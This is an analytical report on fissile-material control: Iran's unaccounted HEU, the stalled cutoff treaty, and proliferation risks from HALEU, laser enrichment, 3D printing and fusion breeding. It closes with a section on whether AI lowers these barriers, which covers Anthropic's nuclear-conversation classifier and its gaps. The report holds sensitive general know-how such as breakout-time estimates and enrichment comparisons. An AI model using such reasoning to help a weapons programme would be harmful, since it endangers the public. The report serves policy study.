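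Iran says the ordinary rules do not cover its situation. In August its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not inspect the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Iran can reasonably ask how inspectors would work safely at a bombed site, and it may worry that their findings would help an attacker choose targets. But these concerns do not explain why it has not told the agency how much uranium it has left.

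On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported to its members that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. According to the report, as quoted by Reuters, the agency did not know the Isfahan enrichment plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. A senior diplomat said the plant's condition was also unknown. By then the agency had been unable to check more than ten significant quantities of HEU for 17 months, while its detection goal was one month.

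### Weighing the delay

Supporters of the 2025 strikes can point out that Iran was already enriching uranium to 60 percent, with no convincing civilian need for it, and that inspections had not stopped the stock from growing. The strikes removed most of Iran's ability to add to that stock. There is no public evidence that Iran has made a weapon since, but this lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would have been before June 2025, because the inspectors who might have noticed an attempt are no longer there.

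The attacks also gave Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. For years its leaders had kept that option open without taking it, and this did not protect the country from two wars in nine months. By November 2026 some members of parliament wanted to leave the NPT. However, the wars may have made other Iranian leaders more cautious, since any attempt to recover the uranium or build a new plant could provoke another attack. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger.

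The delay is more valuable if governments use it to gain control of whatever survived. UN inspectors removed Iraq's HEU after 1991, and Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of LEU to Russia in December 2015 under the nuclear deal. Bombing alone has not given governments control of the surviving material in either country. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving and disposing of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium would probably take weeks if not months and require special engineering machines and protective suits. Without occupying Iran, outsiders could do that only with its consent.

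## The proposed treaty to end production for weapons

The NPT does not stop the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from making more fissile material for weapons, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. A Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) would close that gap by banning the production of HEU and plutonium for nuclear explosives. Governments have discussed the idea at the United Nations since 1993 but have not agreed on any of its text.

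The treaty would leave civilian production legal, unlike the 1946 plan for international ownership. Non-nuclear members of the NPT have already given up making material for weapons and accepted inspections, so the new duties would fall almost entirely on nine countries: the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

A production ban would cap arsenals because every warhead needs kilograms of HEU or plutonium. At the US Department of Energy's threshold of 4 kg per weapon, a tonne of plutonium is enough for 250 weapons. This is only a rough conversion because the real amount varies and many warheads also contain HEU. A ban would not shrink any arsenal, though. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state can reuse the plutonium from old warheads in new ones.

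### Who has stopped and who has not

IPFM estimates that about 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU were in weapons or available for them at the start of 2025, along with about 140 of the 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of these figures are outside estimates, which matter more now because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, ending the official deployment data that SIPRI had relied on.

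| State | Production for weapons | Plutonium in or available for weapons | Weapons at 4 kg each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Stopped: HEU in the late 1980s, plutonium in 1994 | about 88 tonnes | 22,000 |
| United States | Stopped: HEU in 1964, plutonium in 1988 | 38.4 tonnes | 9,600 |
| France | Stopped: plutonium in 1992, HEU in 1996 | about 6 tonnes | 1,500 |
| Britain | Stopped; announced in 1995 | 3.2 tonnes | 800 |
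| China | Thought to have stopped around 1990; never declared | about 3 tonnes | 750 |
| India | Making plutonium | under 1 tonne | under 250 |
| Pakistan | Making plutonium and HEU | under 1 tonne | under 250 |
| Israel | Thought to be making plutonium | under 1 tonne | under 250 |
| North Korea | Able to make both | under 1 tonne | under 250 |

The four declared moratoria are political promises that a government could withdraw at any time. France went furthest by dismantling its military production plants. Russia's last plutonium-producing reactors ran until 2010 because they also heated nearby cities. In a 1997 agreement with the United States, Russia promised not to use their later output in weapons. The agreement subjects about 15 tonnes of this plutonium to American monitoring, though IPFM doubts that any inspections take place now.

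Outsiders would have trouble telling if China resumed producing fissile material for weapons. IPFM does not list China among the countries producing it, but China is building two large breeder reactors, the CFR-600s, which can make plutonium suitable for weapons while generating electricity. The first had been connected to the grid by early 2024, according to Chinese sources cited by IPFM, and the second could follow in 2027. The first uses Russian HEU as its initial fuel. China also has civilian reprocessing plants, and it stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2016. None of this is evidence of military production.

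### From the 1993 resolution to deadlock

In September 1993 President Clinton proposed a worldwide ban on making fissile material for weapons. That December the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a treaty that would be non-discriminatory, multilateral and "internationally and effectively verifiable". The Cold War had just ended, and the largest producers had stopped production or were about to.

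The talks went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which now has 65 members, including every nuclear-armed state. The Conference works by consensus, even on procedure, and has to agree on a new programme of work each year. So any member government can block a negotiation before a text is drafted.

The first obstacle was whether the treaty should cover existing material. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador, spent more than a year looking for a compromise. His March 1995 report, known as the Shannon mandate, repeated the 1993 wording about future production but added that any delegation could raise past production once talks began. That was enough to set up a committee, at least formally. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, recounts that two months later NPT members extended their treaty indefinitely and included a fissile material treaty among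 their aims.

The conference has come close to negotiating twice. In August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, it set up a committee with the Shannon mandate. The committee met for a few weeks, and the conference did not renew it in 1999. China wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In May 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included cutoff negotiations. Pakistan accepted it, then objected to the procedural decisions needed to start, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year. Since 2010 Pakistan has openly blocked the talks.

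Supporters could take the treaty to another forum, as supporters of the nuclear test ban did in 1996, when India blocked the text in Geneva and the General Assembly adopted it instead. But the test ban has still not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. A cutoff treaty without India and Pakistan would mainly bind countries that have already stopped producing fissile material for weapons.

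### What a treaty would have to settle

States disagree about whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, and therefore about its name. *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, by the American security organisation NTI, explains that states wanting to include stocks tend to drop the words "cut-off" and call for a Fissile Material Treaty. Positions in between include requiring states to declare their stocks, or barring them from returning surplus material to weapons. Such a bar would matter to France, which has said it will make new warheads as necessary from material it freed when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s.

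A treaty that defined fissile material as only weapons-grade material would need fewer inspections but would leave out reactor-grade plutonium, which the US government considers usable in weapons. Many states prefer the IAEA's category of material that can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. That category includes all HEU and nearly all separated plutonium.

American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and India is making HEU for its own. The treaty would presumably allow this production because it isn't for explosives. A government could then falsely claim that HEU meant for weapons was naval fuel, and inspectors would struggle to track the material because naval reactor designs are secret. French submarines use LEU, so a ban on new HEU for any purpose is technically possible, but countries with HEU-fueled fleets would have to redesign their reactors.

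The narrower way to verify the treaty is to inspect enrichment and reprocessing plants and track what they make after it takes effect. The broader way is to put the whole civilian nuclear industry of the nuclear-armed states under safeguards like those in other countries. Either would be a large change. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* counts fourteen countries that run enrichment plants, eight of which have nuclear weapons. Less than 1 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium is under international safeguards today. Old military plants also contain particles from past production, so inspectors would have to date a suspicious trace before calling it a violation.

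In 2004 the Bush administration decided that a treaty could not be verified effectively, and two years later it proposed a short one with no international inspections. President Obama returned to supporting a verified treaty in 2009. The Bush administration's objection was partly right, since nobody could guarantee finding a small secret plant. But a state with tonnes of plutonium would gain little from a few hidden kilograms, so more uncertainty would be acceptable in Russia or the United States than in a country with a small arsenal.

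#### The two expert groups

With negotiations in Geneva blocked, the General Assembly asked two groups of 25 governments each to do preparatory work. Pakistan declined to join either. The first group, which reported in 2015, agreed that the Shannon mandate was still the best basis for talks, that the treaty should be legally binding and verifiable, and that differences over its content were no reason to delay. It did not agree on how to treat existing stocks. The second group's 2018 report listed possible provisions on scope, definitions, verification and legal arrangements, with considerations for negotiators to weigh, but did not choose among them.

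So the technical groundwork is fairly complete, and more expert study probably wouldn't move Pakistan.

### Four governments' positions

Pakistan argues that a ban on future production alone would make India's lead permanent. It blames much of the problem on India's 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. India can now import uranium for its inspected power stations and save what it mines for military use. It also has about 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, of which only 0.4 tonnes is under IAEA safeguards. Pakistan therefore wants a treaty that, as its delegation told the UN's disarmament committee, "clearly stipulates stockpiles in its scope". In the same statement, it complained of a "misguided zeal for FMCT" among states that have stopped production but are still enlarging their arsenals. In October 2026 it again attacked discriminatory waivers and selective safeguards,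 according to *Pakistan warns of undermining the nuclear non-proliferation system* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic.

How much this matters depends on the 10 tonnes of breeder-reactor fuel. At 4 kg per weapon, that is enough for 2,500 weapons, many times either country's arsenal. IPFM leaves this fuel out of its weapons total, but India has made no binding promise to keep it out of weapons, and the breeder can produce material better suited to weapons than the fuel it takes in. The uranium argument is sound in principle but matters less for India's dedicated military reactor, Dhruva, which needs only a small fraction of the uranium India mines.

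Blocking the treaty may not help Pakistan, because India also keeps producing and, with its larger industry, could well widen the gap. Pakistan may be betting that it can build enough for its own purposes first, and it has highly enriched uranium for weapons, whereas India makes it for submarines.

India says it supports a verifiable, non-discriminatory treaty, negotiated in Geneva, that covers only future production. It has refused to stop producing fissile material for weapons in the meantime. India measures itself against China as well as Pakistan, so it does not accept that its stock should match Pakistan's. As long as Pakistan objects, India can back the treaty without giving anything up.

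**China** also supports talks in Geneva under the Shannon mandate and opposes covering existing stocks. It has declined to declare a moratorium, probably because a cutoff could limit the growth of its arsenal. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but its 3 tonnes of plutonium (see table) would make only about 750 at 4 kg each. China could use less in each warhead, but it is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that a cutoff might soon constrain.

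The United States has supported a ban on future production under every president since Clinton, though its position on inspections has changed, and it has opposed including existing stocks. It has recently emphasized other issues. In November 2025, it told the United Nations' disarmament committee that China and Russia were to blame for the lack of progress, saying they had not engaged in meaningful arms control, according to the transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

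### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

States that support the treaty in UN votes disagree about what it should cover. In 2025 the General Assembly approved a text on it by 166 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Israel, Pakistan and Iran had asked for votes on the text. Egypt voted in favour but described the text as a decision to keep the subject on the agenda, and said that a credible treaty would have to cover existing stocks. Cuba abstained over the same issue. Some of the 166 therefore want a treaty that India, China and the United States would reject. Pakistan's veto has prevented the negotiations that would show how far apart these states are.

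Japan and other supporters have continued to press for the treaty. A "Friends of the FMCT" group met at ministerial level in September 2025. The United Nations' recording of the meeting, *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting* (2025), runs 43 minutes. Japan, Canada and the European Union were among the sponsors of the United Nations' *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons*, a working paper for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. Britain was the only nuclear-armed state to sponsor it in its own name.

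The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Flatoff and Kimball attribute this mainly to a US-Iranian dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. By then, revisions had already removed or weakened the first draft's references to production moratoria and to dismantling or converting production plants, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the text. Four of those states have publicly stopped production, so their reluctance to put a moratorium in writing is a bad sign for the cutoff. The next review conference is in 2031.

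Pakistan took over the rotating presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 17 August 2026 and held it for the rest of the year's session. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026) quotes Pakistan's foreign ministry on the treaties that the conference and its predecessors have produced. The most recent is the 1996 test ban. As of December 2026, negotiations on a fissile material cutoff treaty had not begun.

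### What it would change for different states

A ban on future production would have almost no effect on the number of Russian and US weapons, because each country has more plutonium than it is likely to use. France had about 290 warheads in 2025 and plutonium for perhaps five times as many, so it could also expand under the treaty. The main new burden for all three countries would be admitting inspectors to plants where inspection has never been mandatory. Only a treaty that covered existing stocks would limit what they could build, and they show no interest in one.

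The treaty would have much more effect on the countries with less than a tonne, because each year of production still adds noticeably to their arsenals. That is why it would be worth having, and also why those countries are in no hurry to agree to it. North Korea would presumably stay out.

The treaty would impose few obligations that a non-nuclear state hasn't already accepted. It would make inspections somewhat fairer, since competing enrichment plants in nuclear-armed states would be inspected too. It could also constrain a state that left the NPT, which would still be bound by the separate production ban and its inspections unless it withdrew from the new treaty as well.

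## Newer routes to weapons-usable material

Nearly all the world's fissile material has come from reactors, gaseous diffusion plants and centrifuges. Four newer technologies could make fissile material easier to get or harder to notice. The table ranks them by how soon and how much they could matter. This ranking is a judgement, and the place of lasers in it could change quickly.

| Rank | Route | State in December 2026 | Barrier it could lower | Basis for the assessments |
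| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reactor fuel enriched to 10–20 percent | Small-scale production; governments are paying for more | Time | Real material, but mostly reactors that do not exist yet |
| 2 | Laser enrichment | First commercial plant licensed but not built | Visibility, perhaps cost | Models and company claims about unbuilt plants |
| 3 | Additive manufacturing (3D printing) | Ordinary industrial tool | Visibility of purchases | Real printers, but no publicly known use in a weapons programme |
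| 4 | Fusion power | No power plant exists | Time | Simulations only |

### Reactor fuel just below 20 percent

Many companies designing new reactors want to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains 10 to 20 percent uranium-235 instead of the usual 3 to 5 percent, so that they can build smaller cores and refuel less often. Ordinary centrifuges can make HALEU, but producing and shipping it by the tonne would be new. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* reports that most advanced reactors need fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent, just below the level at which uranium counts as highly enriched.

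In June 2024 five specialists, including Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Frank von Hippel and the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, argued in the journal *Science* that uranium in this range may be usable in a weapon without further enrichment. A weapon would need far more of it than of weapons-grade uranium. Research reactors, the main users until now, hold only small amounts, but a single new power reactor might hold enough for a weapon. The specialists asked Congress for an updated security assessment of HALEU and suggested either a lower enrichment limit or security closer to that for weapons-usable fuel, according to techyes' *Next generation nuclear energy reactors security weapons proliferation risk*.

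Charles Forsberg, a nuclear engineer at MIT, disagrees. He argues in the article on techyes that a country with enough resources could simply build a plant to make weapons-grade uranium. He thinks the more credible risk is that a country produces and stockpiles HALEU, supposedly for future reactors, and so gets most of the way to weapons-grade material.

That reply is convincing about states but not about thieves, who could not enrich what they stole. The risk of theft depends on whether HALEU can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. As with reactor-grade plutonium, the calculations are classified, so outsiders cannot check them.

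The risk from states is easier to estimate. A state with an enrichment plant of 5,000 SWU a year could make one significant quantity of 90 percent HEU from 20 percent fuel in just over five weeks. Starting from 10 percent fuel, it would need just over two months. Capping civilian fuel at 10 percent would therefore almost double the breakout time and make direct use of the fuel in a weapon much less plausible.

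In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent and justified this by saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The American agreements with Saudi Arabia and South Korea could eventually allow both countries to enrich to about the same level, and a market for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) would give them a commercial reason to do it.

IAEA inspectors can monitor HALEU with their existing methods, but the agency's rules are much more lenient for HALEU than for HEU. At exactly 20 percent enrichment, 125 kg of uranium counts as one significant quantity. Just below 20 percent, a significant quantity is about 380 kg, and the time allowed for detecting a diversion increases from a month to a year. If the *Science* paper is right, such a large change at the 20 percent threshold is hard to defend.

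The supply of enriched uranium for new reactors is growing. Breakthrough Journal reports that Congress has allocated $2.7 billion for a reserve of the fuel, to persuade producers to make it before the reactors are ready. A full year's output from Urenco's planned British plant, if enriched further, would yield nearly 80 significant quantities of HEU.

### Laser enrichment

Laser enrichment uses light of a specific wavelength to add energy mainly to uranium-235 atoms, or to molecules containing them, which changes their behaviour enough for equipment to separate them. American researchers began large-scale work on it in the 1970s but mostly abandoned it as too difficult.

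The leading version of laser enrichment today is SILEX, which the Australian company Silex Systems developed. Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco jointly own Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), the American company that holds the licence to use it. In 2012 GLE received permission to build a plant in North Carolina, but low uranium prices stalled the project, according to CSIS's *SILEX*. GLE completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025.

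On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a GLE plant at Paducah, Kentucky, the site of the last American diffusion plant. The new plant would re-enrich depleted uranium stored there. It could provide up to 6 million SWU a year and enrich uranium to at most 8 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). GLE has not yet made a final investment decision. *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) puts the cost at $1.76 billion and gives 2030 as the target for commercial production.

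#### Smaller and harder to find?

The proposed laser enrichment plant at Paducah would have more than a thousand times the capacity needed to make one significant quantity of HEU a year. The proliferation risk depends on whether a government could secretly build a much smaller one. *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder 2016) models a process that may resemble SILEX, whose details are classified. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites the 2016 estimate that a plant making about 30 kg of 90 percent HEU a year could be smaller than a basketball court.

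NTI compares this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres, but a fairer comparison is with a centrifuge plant built for the same purpose. Glaser and Goldston, in *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*, estimate that a first-generation centrifuge plant making one significant quantity a year would measure perhaps 75 by 75 metres and draw less than 500 kilowatts. Kemp's small plant would fit in a school cafeteria. Such buildings are already hard to recognise in satellite images, so an even smaller one would make less difference to detection than the comparison with a basketball court implies. The saving in electricity is also uncertain. In slides for the National Academies, Snyder noted that it applied to "imagined designs".

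Using lasers may make a programme's purchases harder to detect. Intelligence agencies have learned to look for orders of centrifuge parts, but CSIS points out that high-power lasers and precision optics have many civilian uses. Some equipment would still attract attention. In 2012, Francis Slakey of the American Physical Society said that only about half a dozen manufacturers in the world could make the necessary high-vacuum components (Physics Today, *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology*, 2012). Much of the other equipment may have to be custom-made, and an unusual order can alert a supplier.

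Experts also disagree about how hard the SILEX process is to copy. GLE commissioned a review that concluded a commercial SILEX plant posed no greater proliferation risk than a centrifuge plant. The review called the process's greater technical difficulty the biggest barrier to its spread, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*. It was seven pages long, including three pages of reviewers' biographies, and GLE has not published it. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment dismissed it as unserious and pointed out that A. Q. Khan had copied another supposedly well-protected technology.

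The historical record so far supports the company. Iraq, Iran and South Korea had secret laser enrichment programmes, and none is known to have produced more than tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Richard Lester, a nuclear engineer at MIT, took the slow progress of SILEX as a sign that the process is "not necessarily an easy technology" to abuse, according to Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing*. But Lester said that later advances might have made it easier, and a working plant at Paducah would show other governments that the effort can succeed. Outsiders also do not know how well SILEX can produce HEU. It may suit low enrichment but be too cumbersome at higher levels.

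#### Inspecting a laser plant

SILEX uses uranium hexafluoride, as centrifuges do, so a secret laser plant would still need a conversion plant that inspectors might find. In a report quoted by The National Interest, the IAEA described its experience with laser enrichment as "very limited", because no declared laser enrichment plant under safeguards was operating, and warned that its guidelines were becoming obsolete. CSIS recommends sampling methods and inspector training for laser plants. Paducah would be an obvious place to develop them, but the IAEA can inspect American plants only if the US government offers access, and an earlier US list of sites open to inspection excluded GLE's development and testing areas.

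The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require companies to assess whether a new enrichment technology could spread. The American Physical Society petitioned for such a requirement in 2010. The NRC rejected the petition in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), saying that companies lack the intelligence needed for a meaningful assessment and that other federal agencies already do this work. The State Department had assessed SILEX in 1999, before the technology came to the United States from Australia. The commission was right that a company is badly placed to judge its own product, but its decision left the public with no detailed assessment to examine.

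### Additive manufacturing

Additive manufacturing (3D printing) builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. It might change how a state gets the equipment to enrich uranium or make plutonium, though not the processes themselves. Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* (2015) that a state could receive designs electronically and print parts at home. It would then place fewer orders that export controls can block and intelligence agencies can trace.

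The claim is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Aircraft manufacturers already print demanding metal parts, but no enrichment programme is publicly known to have depended on printed components. Printed metal parts usually need further machining and testing, and fast-spinning machines tolerate few defects. A digital file also doesn't include the know-how that Khan's customers lacked.

3D printing would add little for most states if Kemp is right that they can already make a simple centrifuge with ordinary machine tools. A weaker state might gain more, but Libya failed even with ready-made parts. The number of skilled people needed would fall further only if AI could run the manufacturing.

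The main danger is therefore that agencies would lose some of the warning they get from purchases. They could partly compensate by watching who buys the printers and the specialised metal powders, which still have to cross borders. The United States placed export controls on some advanced metal printers in September 2024. Such controls will become less useful as more countries make their own printers, which has already happened with other machine tools.

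### Breeding fissile material in a fusion plant

Most planned fusion plants would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releasing fast neutrons. A surrounding layer called the blanket captures the heat, and lithium in it absorbs neutrons to make more tritium. If an operator added uranium-238 to the blanket, some of it would turn into plutonium, as it does in an ordinary reactor. Thorium would turn into uranium-233, another fissile isotope, with the same significant quantity as plutonium. The operator would still have to separate the plutonium or uranium-233 chemically.

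A normal fusion plant contains almost no uranium or thorium, so an inspector who found a substantial amount would not have to work out what it was for. Glaser and Goldston used this difference from ordinary reactors in 2012 to compare three kinds of misuse:

- **A secret plant.** Even an optimistic design for a compact device would draw about 40 megawatts and make at most 3.5 kg of plutonium a year. For each significant quantity, that is roughly 180 times the electricity of a small centrifuge plant. They did not consider it credible that anyone could hide one.
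- **Secret production in a declared plant.** A very large power plant could in theory make about 20 kg a week. The authors calculated that inspectors could detect even 8 kg a year, within minutes, from the radiation given off by a sample of the coolant. They had not fully allowed for background radiation at a working plant.
- **Breakout.** A state that expelled inspectors would need one to two months to make its first significant quantity, mostly to reconfigure and restart the plant. Other governments could use that time to stop it before any plutonium existed. In an ordinary reactor, the used fuel already contains some.

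Some researchers have concluded that fusion could be much less risky than fission if designers allow for inspection. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, a 2022 paper, calls covert production "not a credible threat" because it would be practically impossible at a regulated plant, such as one in the United States. This gives little assurance where the government both runs the plant and controls the regulator.

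A smaller plant could also be misused. Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, simulated a compact 500-megawatt design with a molten-salt blanket and found that it could breed one significant quantity in less than six months at full power. This is slower than Glaser and Goldston's maximum rate, which assumes a plant about five times as powerful and much more uranium.

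#### Watching for antineutrinos

A detector outside the reactor might reveal covert production without interrupting the plant. Some of the uranium in the blanket would inevitably split, and its fragments would give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost any shielding. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (Glaser, Goldston and Huber, 2025) simulates a declared 1,500-megawatt fusion plant whose operator secretly makes about 8 kg of plutonium in a month. The simulation includes a one-tonne detector 25 metres away and tests two blanket designs, one of lead and lithium and one of molten salt.

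The signal stood out clearly from cosmic rays and the plant's own radioactivity. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, detecting no sign of fission for 30 days could rule out production of more than about 0.9 kg in the lead-lithium design or 2.4 kg in the molten-salt design.

Slow production is harder to exclude. With the detector alone, inspectors could be sure for more than four years that a lead-lithium plant had not made a significant quantity, but for less than eight months at a molten-salt plant, where the background is stronger. They would therefore also need other checks, such as coolant samples. The simulation assumes that shielding stops nearly all the fusion neutrons before they reach the detector, and it uses a calculated antineutrino yield because nobody has measured the yield from uranium split by neutrons this fast. Thorium would produce a weaker signal.

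#### Rules and lithium before the first plants

The IAEA has not applied safeguards to fusion reactors, and its inspections normally track nuclear material, which a fusion plant is not supposed to have. Goldston and Glaser conclude in *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants* that fusion needs safeguards to be highly attractive for nonproliferation. Governments still have time to write the rules. Ward, Pearson and colleagues (2026) suppose in *Lithium Enrichment Threatens to Curb Fusion Deployment* that about ten commercial plants could be running before 2050 if the more ambitious national plans succeed.

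The choice of lithium may be harder to settle. Ball and colleagues found that enriching the blanket in the isotope lithium-6 substantially slows the breeding of fissile material, and they recommend it as a safeguard. But Ward and colleagues want designers to consider natural lithium, because a large plant could need about 100 tonnes of lithium-6 and the only enrichment method proven at industrial scale uses huge amounts of mercury. Countries have so far enriched lithium on that scale only for nuclear weapons, in which lithium-6 can increase the explosive yield. A fusion industry that used lithium-6 to discourage plutonium production would create a large trade in another weapons material.

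## Whether AI could remove the barrier

Lasers, 3D printers and fusion plants would each change some of the equipment used to make fissile material. AI could affect the work on all of them, as well as on ordinary centrifuges and reactors, because it can do part of the job of the people who design, build and run the plants. Its effect depends on how much of the barrier is a lack of skill rather than the need for uranium, machinery and years of construction.

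### What experts say about present systems

In the second half of 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies, held a series of workshops for nuclear security experts and AI developers. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, concluded that access to nuclear material is the main bottleneck for a non-state group, which might be able to build a crude device using information already public. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also describes access to material as the "principal bottleneck", ahead of hazardous knowledge.

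These two reports are one piece of evidence, since both came out of the same workshops, which the Forum funded. AI companies also have an interest in the Forum's suggestion that it may be better to focus on the security of nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. Still, the Office of Technology Assessment and others ranked fissile material as the main barrier long before any AI company had a stake in the question.

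The workshops covered only theft and sabotage at civilian nuclear sites, partly because outsiders can discuss these without classified information. The organisers were most concerned about "Category I" material, which starts at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. These amounts are a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities. Participants worried mainly that AI could help an attacker make sense of scattered public information, though some pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data. The Forum expects AI to make existing threats worse rather than create new ones.

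Neither report examines whether AI could help a government produce its own fissile material, which is the more important question for the barrier as a whole.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Some AI companies try to stop their models from helping with nuclear weapons at all. In April 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. For a year, NNSA staff tested in a secure environment whether Claude would give dangerous answers. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which it used to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

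Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and raising no false alarms on 80 prompts does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 percent. In real use, where almost every conversation is harmless, that rate would produce many false alarms.

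When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier raised false alarms on real conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, then identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. That result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a determined and patient user.

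Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the effort security theatre. In a passage reproduced in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

This argument is strongest for classified design details, which an AI company shouldn't have, and weaker for anything a capable person could work out from public sources, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. Allison and Herzog note that large models can already produce original proofs and algorithms, so they are no longer limited to what people have written down. A better reason to expect little from the classifier is that it restricts knowledge, while a shortage of material stops most would-be bomb-makers first.

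### What Anthropic's policies cover

Anthropic's formal treatment of nuclear risk has narrowed. Its 2025 policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and required the company to strengthen its safeguards if a model crossed one. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). This threshold was the most relevant to fissile material, since only states can produce it.

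Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons and does not explain why it leaves out nuclear weapons. The company's February 2026 risk report had taken the same approach. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and capability report published with the models, Anthropic again assessed them against chemical and biological thresholds.

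Another threshold in Anthropic's current policy could become relevant to nuclear material. It covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic measures only AI research, because that is easier to assess. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, because AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic has no comparable test for industrial engineering, which would be more relevant to enrichment and reprocessing.

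### The barrier, part by part

| Part of the barrier | What AI might change | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Explain published science, find errors, coach beginners | Experiments to recover know-how that nobody published |
| Skilled labour | Reduce the number of engineers and operators | Hands-on work, until robots can do it |
| Specialised equipment | Make it easier to design and manufacture at home | Good materials, machine tools and testing |
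| Feed material | Improve prospecting and processing | At least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium per significant quantity of HEU |
| Energy | Perhaps make enrichment more efficient | About 8,000 megawatt-days of reactor heat per significant quantity of plutonium |
| Time | Shorten design and prevent some failures | Construction, start-up and production |
| Visibility | Reduce the number of staff and foreign orders | Reactor heat, large buildings, uranium purchases |

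AI could help most directly by supplying expertise. Allison and Herzog expect language models to reduce the need for tacit knowledge and to advise on enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. Khan's customers had drawings that did not explain the design choices, and an AI with good engineering skills might have worked out some of the reasons. Missing knowledge also held back the centrifuge for years, but the basic design is now well known, so AI cannot lower the barrier again by rediscovering it. AI might lower the barrier by making a method such as laser enrichment easier to master.

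Production also needs far more skilled labour than design does. AI could answer operators' questions at any hour and detect faults early, so a programme might need fewer experienced people. But people would still have to install pipes, repair pumps and measure parts. Good advice is also of limited use in the badly run programmes that Hymans describes, because a ruler who overrules his engineers can also ignore advice from AI.

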